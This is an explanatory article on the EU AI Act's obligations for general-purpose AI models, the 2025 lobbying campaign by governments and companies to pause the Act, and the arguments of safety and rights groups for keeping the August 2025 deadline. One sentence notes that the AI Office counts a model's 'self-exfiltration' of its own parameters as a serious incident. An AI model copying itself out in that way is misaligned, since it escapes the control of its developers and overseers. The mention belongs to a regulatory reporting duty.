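# The 2025 campaign to pause the EU AI Act and the defence of its general-purpose AI deadlines

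## What did the AI Act require of general-purpose AI, and from when?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions were set to apply in stages over three years. In mid-2025 companies and several national governments asked the EU to "stop the clock" by passing a short amending law to postpone parts of the Act that did not yet apply. Think tanks, digital-rights groups and academics argued for keeping the dates. The nearest was 2 August 2025, when duties were due to begin for the companies behind general-purpose AI models, such as the models that power ChatGPT and Gemini. Those duties began on time, but the EU later postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems.

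### Models and systems

Calls to pause "the AI Act" treated two sets of rules as one, although they place different obligations on different companies. Marcelin and Killmayer (2025) explain in *AI Act implementation timeline*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A model is a component that becomes part of a system once somebody adds what a user needs, such as an interface, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act. If one company trains a large language model and another uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the first must follow the rules for general-purpose models and the second must follow those for high-risk systems.

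An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists specific uses in eight sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit scoring. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. Either way, before selling the system, the company must meet requirements that include a risk management system, logging, data quality controls and human oversight. It must also supply instructions for use and register the system in an EU database. Most AI software has no such duties. When the Commission prepared its proposal for the Act, the estimate was that 85% of systems would face no requirements at all.

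The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many downstream products. The Act sets no measurable test, so the European Commission provided one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training compute) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters. The test is only indicative. For example, a model trained with ten times as much compute falls outside the rules if it can only transcribe speech.

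The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply whether or not the company charges for the model, and wherever it has its headquarters. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there.

### What every provider owes

*Article 53*, as the European Commission publishes it, sets four duties for all providers of general-purpose models:

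1. Keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it to the authorities on request.
2. Give information to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems, enough for them to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the opt-outs of rights holders who have reserved their works.
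4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The four are duties to document and disclose, plus the copyright policy, and none sets a safety standard that a model has to pass. The second also links the two regimes, because the maker of the hiring tool can hardly describe its system's limits without knowing the limits of the underlying model.

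Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties if their licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model and if they publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

### The extra duties and the 10^25 presumption

"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, meaning serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through the many products built on one model. Providers of such models have four further duties, according to Springlex's online copy of *Article 55* and the Commission's guidelines. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it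 misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track, document and report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The AI Office counts as serious incidents both the theft of a model's parameters and their "self-exfiltration", in which the model itself copies them out. The Commission interprets the duty to assess and mitigate risks as applying for as long as the model exists, including before release.

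This applies to any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, but *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text, adds a presumption that a company can check by calculation. A model is presumed to have the relevant capabilities if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

The guidelines give a formula for estimating that figure from hardware:

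C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak used. Running 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second for 90 days at 40% utilisation gives 10^4 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold. The cumulative total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, even data that the company later discards. The company need not count safety testing or failed experiments.

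A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies plan compute in advance, they may have to notify before training begins. A provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones despite the compute used, but it bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because it treats them as part of managing the risk rather than evidence that there is none. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

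The European Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. The figure was still 10^25 in the Act as amended in July 2026, but the Commission's fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review.

### The original timetable

Article 113 sets the Act's starting dates. In Mishcon de Reya's copy of the original text, the general date is 2 August 2026, with some exceptions. The table gives the dates as they stood during the 2025 campaign, along with a separate deadline for older models from Article 111(3).

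| Date | Provision | What began to apply, or was due to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Article 113(a): Chapters I and II | Definitions, a duty to promote AI literacy among staff, and the bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Article 113(b): Chapter III Section 4, Chapters V, VII and XII, and Article 78, except Article 101 | Duties of general-purpose model providers; governance bodies; penalties for other breaches; confidentiality rules |
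| 2 August 2026 | Article 113, general date | Most of the rest, including high-risk rules for Annex III uses and the Commission's power to investigate and fine model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Article 113(c): Article 6(1); and Article 111(3) | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products; deadline for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The bans came first because the banned practices posed an "unacceptable risk", according to *Recital 179*. The recital is quoted here from artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site run by the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the dispute.

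The Act originally scheduled the model duties to apply a year before the main high-risk rules. In the summer of 2025, the model duties were weeks away, while companies had at least another year before the high-risk rules applied. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, later moved the two high-risk dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 but did not change Article 113(b), which sets the date for the model duties.

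### A year of duties without fines

The words "except Article 101" in the second row delay the fines for general-purpose model providers. The rest of Chapter XII, on penalties, took effect in August 2025, so the drafters had to exclude Article 101 by name. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), pointed out that authorities could fine a company for a prohibited practice from 2 August 2025, but could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026. The Commission's other powers over these providers also began on the later date. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market.

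*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

During the year in between, the duties were binding but the Commission did not fine providers for breaching them. A company that published no training summary in October 2025, for example, faced no fine from the Commission that autumn. The Commission stated in its guidelines that the lack of enforcement did not call the duties into question. From the start, providers had to notify it of models above the threshold, and it could decide whether a model carried systemic risk. The Commission promised in the guidelines to fine, from 2 August 2026, providers "who are not fully compliant on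 that date". That wording suggests more interest in whether a company complied in August 2026 than in its breaches during the year before, though it does not quite rule out fines for those earlier breaches.

Two models from one imaginary company show how the dates work.

The company releases model A on 15 September 2025. It must meet all the duties from that day, and the Commission can fine it for a breach from 2 August 2026. If model A is above 10^25 operations and was already in training on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected the company to notify it earlier, by 16 August 2025.

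Model B came out in March 2025. Because it was on the market before 2 August 2025, the company has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. By then the Commission will have had its enforcement powers for a year, so it can penalise breaches from the day the obligations apply to model B. Model B thus gets almost two years longer to comply than the newer model.

If the company improved model B and released the new version in January 2026, that version would keep the 2027 deadline, because the Commission treats everything the same provider builds on one large pre-training run (the long initial training that gives a model its general abilities) as a single model. Only a fresh pre-training run would start a new model with immediate duties. This reading is generous to companies that keep updating an older base, but it comes from Commission guidelines that do not bind providers, and the EU's Court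 of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means. For older models, the Commission has also conceded that companies need not retrain them where that is impossible, or reconstruct training records where the burden would be disproportionate, provided they disclose and justify the gaps.

### The AI Office, the code and the standards

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Only the Commission can enforce the duties on their providers, so a model company deals with one regulator instead of 27 national ones. National authorities oversee most high-risk systems, although the AI Office also monitors systems built by the same company as the underlying model. For the early period, the AI Office promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" and encouraged companies to talk to it informally while they were still training a model.

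The code of practice is a voluntary document that translates the Act's broad duties into specific measures. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, and more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. The code was published in July 2025, weeks before the duties began. Signing it gives a company a simpler way to show compliance, and the AI Office promised not to fault signatories in the first year for commitments they had not yet put into practice. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and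 they can expect more requests for information. Signing does not guarantee compliance, though the Commission may count it in a company's favour when setting a fine.

Harmonised standards are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, and they carry more legal weight than the code. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the law presumes it has met the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. For general-purpose models, the code fills the gap until such standards exist, and the Commission can adopt its own common specifications if the standards are late or inadequate. Providers of high-risk systems had no equivalent code to use in the meantime. They were counting on standards to turn requirements such as "human oversight" into something an engineer could build and test, and those standards were behind schedule.

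## Who asked for a pause in 2025, and why?

In 2025, critics of the AI Act most often pointed to the late standards and the unfinished code of practice. Some wanted to postpone every major duty for two years, while others wanted more time only for rules that still lacked guidance.

### Pressure from the United States

On 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned political leaders and technology executives at a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*. The same month, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft code of practice "unworkable and infeasible" and said Meta would not sign it as it stood. He added that the US administration was ready to defend American technology companies and that Meta would make sure the administration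 understood "what we experience", according to Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli, in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. An Alphabet executive complained that the draft went too far on copyright and third-party model testing.

By late April the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments. Volpicelli and colleagues, citing people familiar with the letter, described it as an attempt to stop the code in its current form. *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025), which draws on a detailed commentary, reported a larger request, for the Commission to pause the implementation of the AI Act or at least repair the code. The Americans wanted the code to be more flexible and less prescriptive, to protect trade secrets better and to clarify how it related to EU copyright law. These detailed demands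 all concerned the code, so Washington may have cared more about its content than about the Act's dates.

### Poland's proposal and the ministers' meeting

In the first half of 2025 Poland held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate laws. Poland had made simplifying digital law a priority, and on 10 April it brought thirteen industry associations and alliances, including BusinessEurope and DigitalEurope, to a round table with Commission officials. According to DLA Piper's *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application* (2025), reports in May suggested that the Commission might postpone parts of the Act that did not yet apply.

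Poland put the idea in writing on 2 June in a note for a meeting of telecommunications ministers, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). One entry suggested reusing the "stop-the-clock" mechanism with which the EU had just postponed some sustainability rules. The EU would move a law's application dates if "compliance tools like standards" were not available. Poland gave two examples, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. The note contained no new dates and did not single out general-purpose models. Poland attributed the idea to stakeholders and offered it for further analysis. It was not yet draft legislation, which only the Commission can propose.

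Supporters nevertheless welcomed it as a plan to delay the Act. On the day of the meeting, Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, strongly backed the delay. They argued that the Act's language was too broad, its obligations were unclear, and its demands were already penalising developers and small businesses.

At the ministers' meeting in Luxembourg on 6 June, Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, advocated pausing or postponing certain parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Jan Kavalírek, the Czech deputy minister of industry and trade, asked for two more years, saying that requirements of such scale and complexity needed more time, "especially for private stakeholders". Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, reported that Kavalírek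 wanted to postpone everything not yet in effect, whereas heise online's *AI Regulation* mentions only some of those provisions. Postponing everything would have delayed the duties for general-purpose models, which were due eight weeks later.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was more cautious, saying his government was "very open to reviewing the extension of implementation deadlines" because the technical standards were late, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025). His Danish counterpart, Caroline Stage Olsen, called for a moratorium on new digital rules and a reform of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to remove barriers to AI development. That moratorium would have blocked future laws without changing the AI Act's dates. By October, when Denmark held the Council presidency, she also supported a pause, citing the late standards for high-risk systems, according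 to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

Spain's minister, Oscar López, supported simplification but not a pause. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," he said.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that if standards and guidelines came late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts" of the Act, according to Andrews. She gave no dates. She also told the ministers that the discussion had already made companies less willing to engage with the process. A company that expects a postponement has little reason to pay for compliance work now.

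Five days later, Standerski explained what Poland wanted in an interview published in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025). He said other governments had told him they wanted enforcement "under some conditions" and not a freeze. Technical standards had to be in place for high-risk systems, and the code of practice for general-purpose models. Without the code, he asked, "how should we introduce general-purpose AI in our countries?" This went further than the Commission's internal discussions, which had so far covered only the high-risk rules.

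He also recognised that the model duties would apply in August, before the Commission expected to propose changes to the law in the last quarter of the year. As a stopgap, he suggested an informal agreement that the Commission would not take member states to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to implement the Act. This seems unlikely to have helped the companies that make models, since they answer to the Commission and not to national authorities.

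Standerski warned against a pause without conditions and acknowledged that any postponement could lead industry to delay its own work on the standards. He described a debate between people who feared that conditional dates would mean no enforcement at all and people who thought a delay of, say, six months would change nothing. Both concerns are reasonable, because an open-ended delay gives the companies that help write the standards less reason to finish them, while a fixed delay can run out before the standards are ready.

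### Sweden takes the question to the summit

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, took up the complaint on 23 June, when he told the Swedish parliament's EU committee that it was confusing for the AI Act to take effect without common standards. He warned that Europe could keep falling behind technologically and that new products might not reach the European market. In his opening statement, printed in Riksdagen's *Information och samråd inför möte i Europeiska rådet den 26–27 juni 2025* (2025), he promised to raise this at that week's European Council, the summit of EU leaders, but did not explicitly ask for a pause.

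Two days later his office went further and confirmed that he would raise pausing the Act's implementation at the summit, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025), which called him the first head of government to seek a pause. After the summit, the Swedish minister Jessica Rosencrantz told the same committee that Kristersson had raised the AI rules and the need to get common standards in place as the EU introduced more of the rules, as recorded in Riksdagen's *Uppteckningar vid EU-nämndens sammanträden* (2025). In July he wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asking for a grace period for the Act, according to MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025).

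### The industry appeals

The technology lobby group CCIA Europe used the opening of the summit on 26 June to ask EU leaders for a "stop-the-clock" intervention. Its members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, according to InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*. In *AI Act* (2025), CCIA Europe asked for implementation to be postponed "until all missing elements are in place", explicitly including the rules for general-purpose models, and for companies to then have a fair period in which to comply. The pause would have had no fixed end, because its length would have depended on how quickly the Commission and the standards bodies finished their work.

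Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health technology company Kry, drafted a separate letter within days of Kristersson's remarks, which he said had inspired him. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) made the letter public on 30 June, when it had the support of close to 30 founders, investors and executives. They included Anton Osika of Lovable, a Swedish AI coding company, and Steffen Tjerrild of Synthesia, which makes AI video software. According to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025), the signatories pointed to the delayed code of practice and asked for a pause until there was legal clarity. They named no fixed period, but wrote that a "well-calibrated pause does not equate to delay for delay's sake".

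The best-known appeal came on 3 July from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. In an open letter to von der Leyen and three other commissioners, headed "Stop the Clock", the signatories asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" before the Act's main duties took effect. They named both the obligations for general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and those for high-risk systems, due in August 2026. A two-year delay would have moved the model obligations to August 2027 and the first main group of high-risk rules to August 2028.

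The signatories complained that the code was still missing, but they asked for a two-year pause regardless of when the Commission published it. They wanted to postpone the duties themselves as well as their enforcement. The Commission could not fine model providers before August 2026 anyway, so delaying enforcement alone would not have helped a company worried about the summer of 2025.

Press reports disagree about how many executives signed. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025) gives 44 chief executives and SpaceDaily gives 46 executives, while heise online titled its report *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The coalition's website lists 58 names, perhaps because more people signed later. Six represent associations or the coalition itself. The other 52 represent companies, including Airbus,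 ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, TotalEnergies, and the model developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs.

Alphabet and Meta are not on the list, although Tech Defused's *EU CEOs want to stall the AI Act* names both as signatories. The most likely explanation is confusion with the lobby group's appeal from the previous week. Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, includes Siemens, but the signatory is Siemens Energy, a separate company.

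At the same time, Google and several other companies made a narrower request for a grace period to comply with the code. Kroet quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that officials and member states were considering the end of 2025 for putting the code into practice. Because the code is voluntary, a grace period would not have changed the Act's duties or dates.

Virkkunen had promised a decision on a pause by late August, as Roccia reported in *A view from Brussels*. But Regnier ruled out any pause on 4 July, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

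### What each side wanted to postpone

| Who, and when in 2025 | What they wanted to postpone | For how long | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government, April | Implementation of the AI Act | No public figure | Fixing the code of practice was the minimum alternative |
| Poland, note of 2 June | Application dates of the AI Act and other digital laws | No fixed period | Only where compliance tools such as standards were missing |
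| Standerski for Poland, 11 June | High-risk rules and, if necessary, general-purpose duties | No fixed period | Only if the standards or the code were not ready |
| Virkkunen for the Commission, 6 June | "Some parts" of the Act, as a possibility | No fixed period | Only if standards and guidelines were late |
| Czech Republic, 6 June | All parts not yet in place (Andrews) or some of them (heise online) | Two years | None reported |
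| Germany, 6 June | Open to reviewing the Act's deadlines | No fixed period | Justified by the late standards |
| Denmark, 6 June | New digital rules, not the AI Act's existing dates | No fixed period | None reported |
| Sweden, late June | Implementation of the Act, with no parts singled out | No fixed period | Justified by the lack of common standards |
| CCIA Europe, 26 June | Implementation of the Act, including general-purpose duties | Until the framework was complete, plus time to comply | All missing elements in place |
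| Founders and investors, 30 June | Rollout of the Act | No fixed period | Until there was legal clarity |
| EU AI Champions Initiative, 3 July | Both general-purpose and high-risk obligations | Two years | None |

Only Poland's government explicitly discussed postponing the general-purpose duties, and only if the code was late, though the Czech request may also have covered them. The ministers based most of their arguments on technical standards, which mattered mainly for high-risk systems. The companies behind the 3 July letter therefore asked for considerably more than the governments whose discussions they welcomed.

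### The case for a pause

Supporters of a pause started from the EU's timetable, under which companies were supposed to have the code or the standards before the duties applied. The code was due on 2 May 2025, three months before the model duties. By June the Commission expected to publish it in early July, after which the Commission and the member states still had to assess whether it was adequate. Bertuzzi pointed out that if any government asked for changes, the code might not be ready by 2 August. In that case, model developers would have had to decide for themselves what counted as an adequate copyright policy.

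Companies facing the high-risk rules had longer to prepare but also more to do. Roccia pointed out that they would have at most a year to learn what good compliance looked like and put it into practice, often across their supply chains. On this view, a pause would only restore the preparation time that the EU's own delays had used up. CCIA Europe made this argument when it asked for a "fair compliance window".

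Kai Zenner, head of staff to the German member of the European Parliament Axel Voss, told Andrews that Voss and others had warned during the negotiations on the Act that the deadlines were too short. Even so, Zenner thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans at the first sign of opposition.

Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer at Hogan Lovells, was less worried. He recalled that data protection authorities gave companies some time to adjust after the Court of Justice, in the *Schrems* cases, twice struck down the legal basis for sending personal data to the United States. That leniency came from the regulators and did not change the law.

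If the guidance in the code arrives three months late, the obvious remedy is to delay the model duties by about three months. To justify a two-year delay, the signatories of the July letter needed another reason, and they cited the EU's plan to simplify its digital laws.

The Commission was preparing a package of amendments to those laws for late 2025, so companies could spend money complying with the existing rules and then have to adapt to new ones. The signatories wanted the two-year pause to give companies a reasonable time to prepare and the EU time to simplify the rules further, and asked the Commission to put "regulatory quality over speed". They did not ask it to repeal the Act, and said they were committed to trustworthy AI under "simplified and practical" regulation. Standerski also wanted amendments that would make EU digital law more coherent, but said it was "not the time to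 go back to 2020", before the Act existed.

Supporters could point to overlapping laws as examples of what needed simplifying. The Council of the EU's note gives the example of companies that use algorithms to allocate tasks, such as delivery platforms that assign orders to couriers. According to the note, the EU's directive on platform work requires these companies to assess their systems every two years after putting them into use, while the AI Act requires a risk assessment every year and in advance. Different authorities enforce the two laws. Stakeholders also saw a conflict between the GDPR, which limits companies to collecting the personal data they need, and the EU's ambition to have more AI trained in Europe. Operators of critical infrastructure complained that they had to prepare for the AI Act and a directive on resilience at the same time.

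Differences in how countries apply the Act could add to the burden. Standerski called 27 different ways of implementing it "the worst-case scenario". Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs and policy, feared that without a common baseline, national authorities would enforce different rules, "splintering the single market and erecting costly compliance walls". That concern applies mainly to high-risk systems, since model providers have a single regulator.

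The founders worried most about cost. Julia Elf, co-founder of Schildt's new company Elfcare, told Sifted that large companies could afford lawyers and compliance staff but start-ups might not have the resources. The same legal bill takes a much bigger share of a small company's budget. Elf expected some start-ups to leave Europe and some investors to avoid European companies, which would reduce innovation and concentrate the market. On this view, rules often associated with restraining the largest technology companies would protect them from competition.

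The industrial companies behind the July letter were also thinking about the use of AI in sectors such as energy, manufacturing and defence. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened the growth of European champions and could prevent all industries from using AI widely enough to compete globally. They cited Mario Draghi's diagnosis of Europe's weak competitiveness. Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, joined the calls for a pause that autumn. The companies wrote that a postponement would also show investors around the world that the EU was serious about simplifying its rules.

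To show what was at stake, CCIA Europe cited a Commission projection that AI would add €3.4 trillion to the EU economy by 2030. That figure covers the expected benefit of AI as a whole and does not measure how much of it the Act would cost or a pause would save.

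## How did safety-oriented groups argue for keeping the dates?

When the companies published their "Stop the Clock" letter on 3 July 2025, their opponents were mostly focused on the code of practice. Safety-oriented groups, the think tanks and institutes concerned mainly with severe risks from advanced AI, had spent June trying to stop the Commission from weakening it. They began defending the dates once a pause looked possible. Rights groups, consumer organisations and academics joined them, for partly different reasons.

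### The letter of 25 June

On 25 June more than 40 academics and civil-society organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist, as well as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. They warned that the major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing" around new models, according to *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which signed the letter and has Russell on its board.

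The signatories had three requests, according to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*:

1. Outside experts should have to test models with systemic risk, so that a company's hurry to release a model does not decide whether its safeguards count as adequate.
2. The code should have a procedure for regular updates, and a faster one for imminent large-scale threats.
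3. The Commission should expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and the AI Office as a whole to 200, about as many as enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

All three concern the content of the code or the means of enforcing the rules, so the Commission could have granted them and still postponed the duties by two years.

The signatories called the code proportionate and described it as a minimum baseline. They wrote that most of its obligations would fall on five to fifteen companies and would overlap with what the industry already did. If so, those companies needed little extra time. Catelijne Muller signed as president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, whose *Open Letter* warned that lobbyists were making a final push to water down the code or "derail it all together" before 2 August.

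Muller rejected the idea that regulation stifles innovation, arguing that "a true innovator designs a car with brakes". This addresses objections to safety rules in general, but not the companies' complaint that nobody had yet told them what safety measures the rules required.

The signatories replied that weaker rules for model providers shift the burden of compliance to start-ups and other small firms. If a provider has not tested and documented its model's limits, a start-up that builds on it has to do that work itself, with much less access to the model.

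### From the code to the clock

On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) were still writing about the code, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Paul Nemitz is a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, an AI governance think tank. They objected that the Commission had given a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft. They thought some officials were judging the code's success by whether companies signed it, which let every company win concessions by threatening not to sign. They pointed out that the Commission could adopt the code without any signatures and so make it the official way of assessing compliance.

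They argued that companies often call a new rule unworkable and then comply. This argument also applies to a pause, though they did not discuss one. Google at first claimed that it could not handle requests under the EU's "right to be forgotten", but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Carmakers did much the same with emission limits. These cases show that companies can meet rules they have called impossible, but not that they could have done so by the original deadline.

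The *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (EDRi, 2025) is dated 9 July and addressed to Henna Virkkunen and two other commissioners. Its signatories wrote that they "firmly oppose any attempt to delay or re-open the AI Act". Kroet (2025), in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*, counted more than 50 organisations, but the letter lists 43 organisations and nine individuals, mostly academics. Most of the organisations work on rights or consumer protection, such as Amnesty International, Access Now and the consumer federation BEUC. The Future Society also signed, but the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, did not.

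The signatories wanted the Commission to focus on enforcing the Act as it stood. They wrote that any change should follow a full impact assessment and a public consultation. They also asked the Commission to set up the Advisory Forum, which did not yet exist. The Act requires this body so that civil society has a formal say in how the law works.

The fullest case for keeping the general-purpose date came a day later from Risto Uuk, head of EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, and Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Neither was neutral. Uuk's institute had taken part in drafting the code, and Caroli had worked on AI policy for Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) argued that the companies had confused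 the code with the law. The duties are in the Act itself, and companies had known since mid-2024 when they would begin, with or without the code.

They also argued that the complaint about a missing code was out of date. Participants in the drafting had seen an overview of the final text on 3 July, the day the companies published their letter, and the Commission released the code a few hours after the article appeared. The code's late release could still be a reason for a short pause, though no longer for an open-ended one, since companies had only 23 days to read the final text before the duties began.

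SaferAI, Pour Demain, CeSIA, the Centre for Future Generations and the Berlin think tank interface also work on European AI policy, but they do not appear to have published a position on the pause in these months. Some of them may have signed the letter of 25 June, since CAIDP and CADE name only a few of its signatories. SaferAI and interface published on the code instead. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84*, Lisa Soder of interface and an official from the AI Office wrote that the office needed more technical expertise and the political will to resist American pressure. Both points assume that the duties apply, but neither is an argument about when they should begin.

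### Could companies' own promises fill the gap?

The argument most particular to the safety-oriented groups starts from the models themselves. Nobody set it out in quite this form, but its parts are in the letter of 25 June:

1. General-purpose models are becoming more capable, and the risks from them are growing.
2. Until the legal duties apply, most of the protection against those risks comes from tests and disclosures that companies undertake voluntarily.
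3. Commercial pressure to release models quickly is leading companies to do less of both.
4. Therefore a pause would prolong Europe's reliance on safeguards that are already getting weaker.

Outsiders could check only the third premise at the time, and there was good evidence for it on transparency. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card, which describes a model's testing and limits, until weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Outsiders see much less of the testing itself. The Financial Times reported that April that OpenAI had cut the time it gave safety testers from months to days, but the report relied on people familiar with the process rather than published records.

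But Caroli and Uuk noted that many of the companies had signed the Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary safety pledges from 2024, and had published safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, acknowledged around the same time that the code largely matched the industry's best practice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* similarly describes the code as formalising what companies already did.

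A company can publish a framework in February and still rush its tests in April, because a framework is a promise about future testing. But "drastically" was a strong word when the public record consisted of late or missing reports at two large companies and one well-sourced newspaper story about testing at one of them. The signatories were probably right that there was a retreat, but it is harder to say how far it had gone or how many providers had joined it.

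The defenders also claimed both that companies already did nearly everything the code asked and that companies had cut back on safety, which are hard to reconcile. If the first claim is right, the duties would be easy to meet but would add little safety. If the second is right, they would add more safety but take more work to meet. One way to reconcile the claims is to treat the law as a minimum standard. It requires little extra work from a company that keeps its promises, and it binds a company that would otherwise drop them when a competitor releases a better model.

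This floor would have been weak during the first year, when there were no fines and keeping the date could not force a company to lengthen its tests. But the two-year pause would have delayed the first possible fine until at least August 2027. Questions about compliance also remained after the duties began in August. Uuk (2025) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* in September that OpenAI was facing questions about whether GPT-5, released a few days after the duties began, met the Act's requirements.

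Some critics of the industry did not accept the more dramatic versions of the first premise. In November more than 70 AI scientists asked von der Leyen to retract her statement that AI would approach human reasoning the following year, according to RTÉ. One of them, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, objected to EU leaders promoting "AI hype". Their letter was not about the Act's dates, but it shows why rights groups could oppose a pause without arguing that capabilities were advancing rapidly. The safety argument does not depend on human-level reasoning either, since a model could help someone plan a cyberattack long before it reasoned like a person.

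### The burden on a few companies

Caroli and Uuk's second argument was that the burden of compliance was manageable. The strictest duties apply only to the handful of companies that make models with systemic risk. The remaining duties, on transparency and copyright, "should be feasible for any model provider". A pause would therefore spare a few large companies some work they could manage, while leaving everyone else without the protection. Caroli and Uuk concluded that the obstacle was companies' unwillingness to comply.

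This argument is persuasive for the systemic-risk duties but weaker for the four basic duties, which also apply to small providers. Caroli and Uuk asserted that the basic duties were feasible but did not estimate their cost. They conceded that the companies' published frameworks had the most room for improvement on transparency and copyright, so existing practice overlapped least with the duties that applied to the most companies.

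Caroli and Uuk's argument about general-purpose models also does not support keeping the dates for the high-risk rules, which cover many small companies.

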